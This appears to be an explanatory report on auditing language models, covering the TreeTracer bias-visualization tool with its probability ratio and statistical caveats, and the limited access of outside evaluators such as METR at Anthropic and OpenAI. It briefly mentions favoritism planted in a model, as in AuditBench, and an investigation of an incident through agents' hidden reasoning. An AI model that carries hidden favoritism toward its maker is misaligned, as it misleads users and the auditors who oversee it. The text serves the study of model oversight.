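Some faults show up only as a difference between many answers, so a transcript of one answer can't reveal them. *Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) presents TreeTracer, a display built to look for bias of this kind. The user writes a prompt with a gap, such as "[Placeholder] decided to work as", and chooses two groups of words to fill it, such as male and female names. In the case studies, the system used 15 words from each group and collected 15 answers for each word, or 225 answers per group.

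A program sorts the answers by grammatical structure and keeps the most common structures. It then merges answers that begin the same way into a branching diagram, with thicker branches for more probable words. A second language model assigns important words to categories, so that a river bank and a financial bank stay on separate branches. The user can correct these categories, and the system reuses the corrections in later runs.

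A word that never appears in one group's answers may still have been fairly likely there. TreeTracer therefore goes back to the model and asks for the probability of each word after the prompts from both groups. If $P(t\mid A)$ is the average probability of the word $t$ for group $A$, the display shows

$$R = \frac{P(t\mid A)}{P(t\mid A)+P(t\mid B)}.$$

Suppose the model continues with "she" with probability 0.80 for "nurse" and 0.60 for "receptionist" in group $A$, and 0.15 for "doctor" and 0.05 for "mechanic" in group $B$. The averages are 0.70 and 0.10, so $R$ is 0.70/(0.70 + 0.10), or 0.875. Averages of 0.0007 and 0.0001 would give the same ratio, so an auditor should also look at both averages to see how likely the word is.

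Pelossi and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter version of the Apertus model what people with male and female names want to become after graduating. The share for female names was 49% for "lawyer", 41% for "doctor", 60% for "teacher" and 31% for "professional". The researchers conclude that the model treats some professions fairly but still relies on gender for others.

Two lists of 15 names will seldom give exactly 50%, even if all the names are male. Running the same comparison on two lists of male names would show how far from 50% a ratio can be by chance. The user also chooses which branches to discuss after seeing all of them, so the multiple comparisons problem applies here too.

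The height of each word's box is also easy to misread. It represents what Pelossi and colleagues call the word's global probability. The program adds up the word's probabilities over all the answers that contain it at that point, but divides the sum by the number of answers whose grammatical structure it kept. If 50 answers contain "research" with a probability of 0.3 each, and the program kept five of them, the result is 15/5, or 3. This can't be a probability, because it exceeds 1, but a tall box is a useful sign that the display has left out many similar answers.

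A preliminary user study suggests that the display reduces mental effort and helps people detect bias. The comparison is the most promising part for an auditor. One group of words could be employers, including the company that made the model, and a difference between the answers could expose favoritism like that planted in AuditBench. The auditor would need an interface that returns the probability of any word she asks about, which a chat window doesn't provide.

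### What outside auditors can see

Outside evaluators often have much less access to a model than these tools require. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested how much the model might speed up AI research. METR ran five tasks over ten business days through an API, a connection for sending text to the model and receiving its answers. METR wasn't paid, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary before METR approved the final text. METR says the summary doesn't attempt to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. This kind of testing would probably fall at the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance.

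At OpenAI, the investigators saw far more, including raw chains of thought hidden from the public, and they interviewed nine researchers in some depth. But they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The investigation didn't cover the company's response to the incident.

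OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The private version contained over 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR admits that when it made judgement calls during drafting, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions.

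A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* blamed OpenAI for these terms. The commenter wanted a neutral investigator with editorial independence and the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents. If companies wouldn't agree to that, the commenter thought lawmakers should consider requiring it for serious incidents. The terms became more generous during the investigation only because OpenAI chose to invite the investigators back twice and give them more data.

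Outside evaluators may get better access. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators on September 12, 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this. There seems to be no public account yet of an embedded evaluator's work. Opus 5.5 came out ten days later, but METR's ten business days of access must have begun before the pledge, so the limits on that access don't show that Anthropic broke its commitment.

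Embedded evaluators could solve some of the problems METR had at OpenAI, since someone who is there all year can keep asking for missing records. They could use a feature browser or an attribution graph only if the companies let them run their own analyses on the weights and activations.
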